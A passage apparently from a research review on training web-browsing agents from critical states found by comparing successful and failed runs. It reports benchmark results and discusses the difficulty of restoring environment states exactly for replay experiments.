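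To find those steps, a program compares a successful and a failed run of the same task. It works backwards from the end, looking for a pair of steps where the two agents saw similar pages but acted differently. It compares the web address, the visible page elements, the agent's notes and its progress through the task, and looks for signs that the difference explains the failure. It also compares some short successful runs with long ones to find detours. In one comparison, both agents were trying to edit a job application and had reached the same sign-in panel, but one clicked the sign-in button and the other scrolled away.

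The program keeps only the page and the action from the successful run. This produced about 4,500 critical states. The advantage over picking the last moments before a failure is that the task could probably still be completed, since another agent succeeded from a similar state.

During training, the agent proposes eight actions for each state. Each action earns 1 for matching the successful action exactly, 0.7 for getting the essential part right, 0.3 for being the right type of action with a wrong detail, and 0 otherwise. Training favours actions that score above the group's average. If all eight were bad, this would favour the least bad one. In that case, and when all eight score about the same, the program instead trains the agent directly on the correct action. The agent can therefore learn an action that it never tries on its own, whereas RICE relies on exploration to find such actions.

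The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on three sets of live websites.

| Agent and training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, imitation only | 82.65 | 59.44 | 55.39 |
| 8B, then critical states | 86.39 | 66.44 | 57.74 |
| 8B, then all states | 84.41 | 60.78 | 52.99 |
| 32B, imitation only | 86.45 | 66.11 | 51.62 |
| 32B, then critical states | 87.64 | 68.11 | 59.28 |

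Training on the critical states raised both agents' scores on all three benchmarks, by between 1.2 and 7.7 points. Training on all the states instead gave scores 2.0, 5.7 and 4.8 points lower than this, and on WebTailBench it left the agent below its starting score. Removing the direct training on correct actions lowered the 8B agent's scores by 1.7, 5.9 and 1.0 points.

The comparison with all states resembles a random-state control, since most of those states are routine. But the critical states come only from tasks on which some run failed or took a detour, and these tasks are probably harder than average. The gain could therefore come partly from practising harder tasks rather than from finding the right steps in them. A stricter control would draw 4,500 random states from the same tasks.

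Liu and colleagues have evidence that the search found states the agent tended to get wrong. Before this stage of training, the 8B agent gave the correct actions a lower average log-probability than the wrong ones, and afterwards it gave them a slightly higher one. However, they never put the correct action into the failed run to test whether the run would then succeed. The training reward only measures agreement with the successful run, so a different action that would also have worked may get no reward.

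### Runs that cannot be restored exactly

Liu and colleagues train on recorded pages because live websites are hard to reset. Prices change, bookings sell out, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent. Matching similar pages from separate runs is a substitute for a reset, but two pages can look alike while the agents' shopping baskets or earlier choices differ. The action that worked in one run might then fail in the other.

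Even a simulated environment can be hard to restore exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored identical copies and continued each one with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments. When that position was also saved, all 24 restored runs matched the originals.

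Comparing copies restored from the same state would have missed the fault, because they all had the same wrong position and so always matched. Checking the final result would have missed it too, because the program retried failed tool calls and the result never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to compare restored runs with the original, unedited run and report how often they match.

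The online shop in *ReplayRCA* avoids this problem because its tools involve no chance, but the agent's choices still involve chance. Developers who use a language model over the internet often cannot make it repeat its answers exactly. In that case, repeated replays can show that a correction raises the success rate from a certain step, but they cannot show what would have happened in the original run if only that step had been different.
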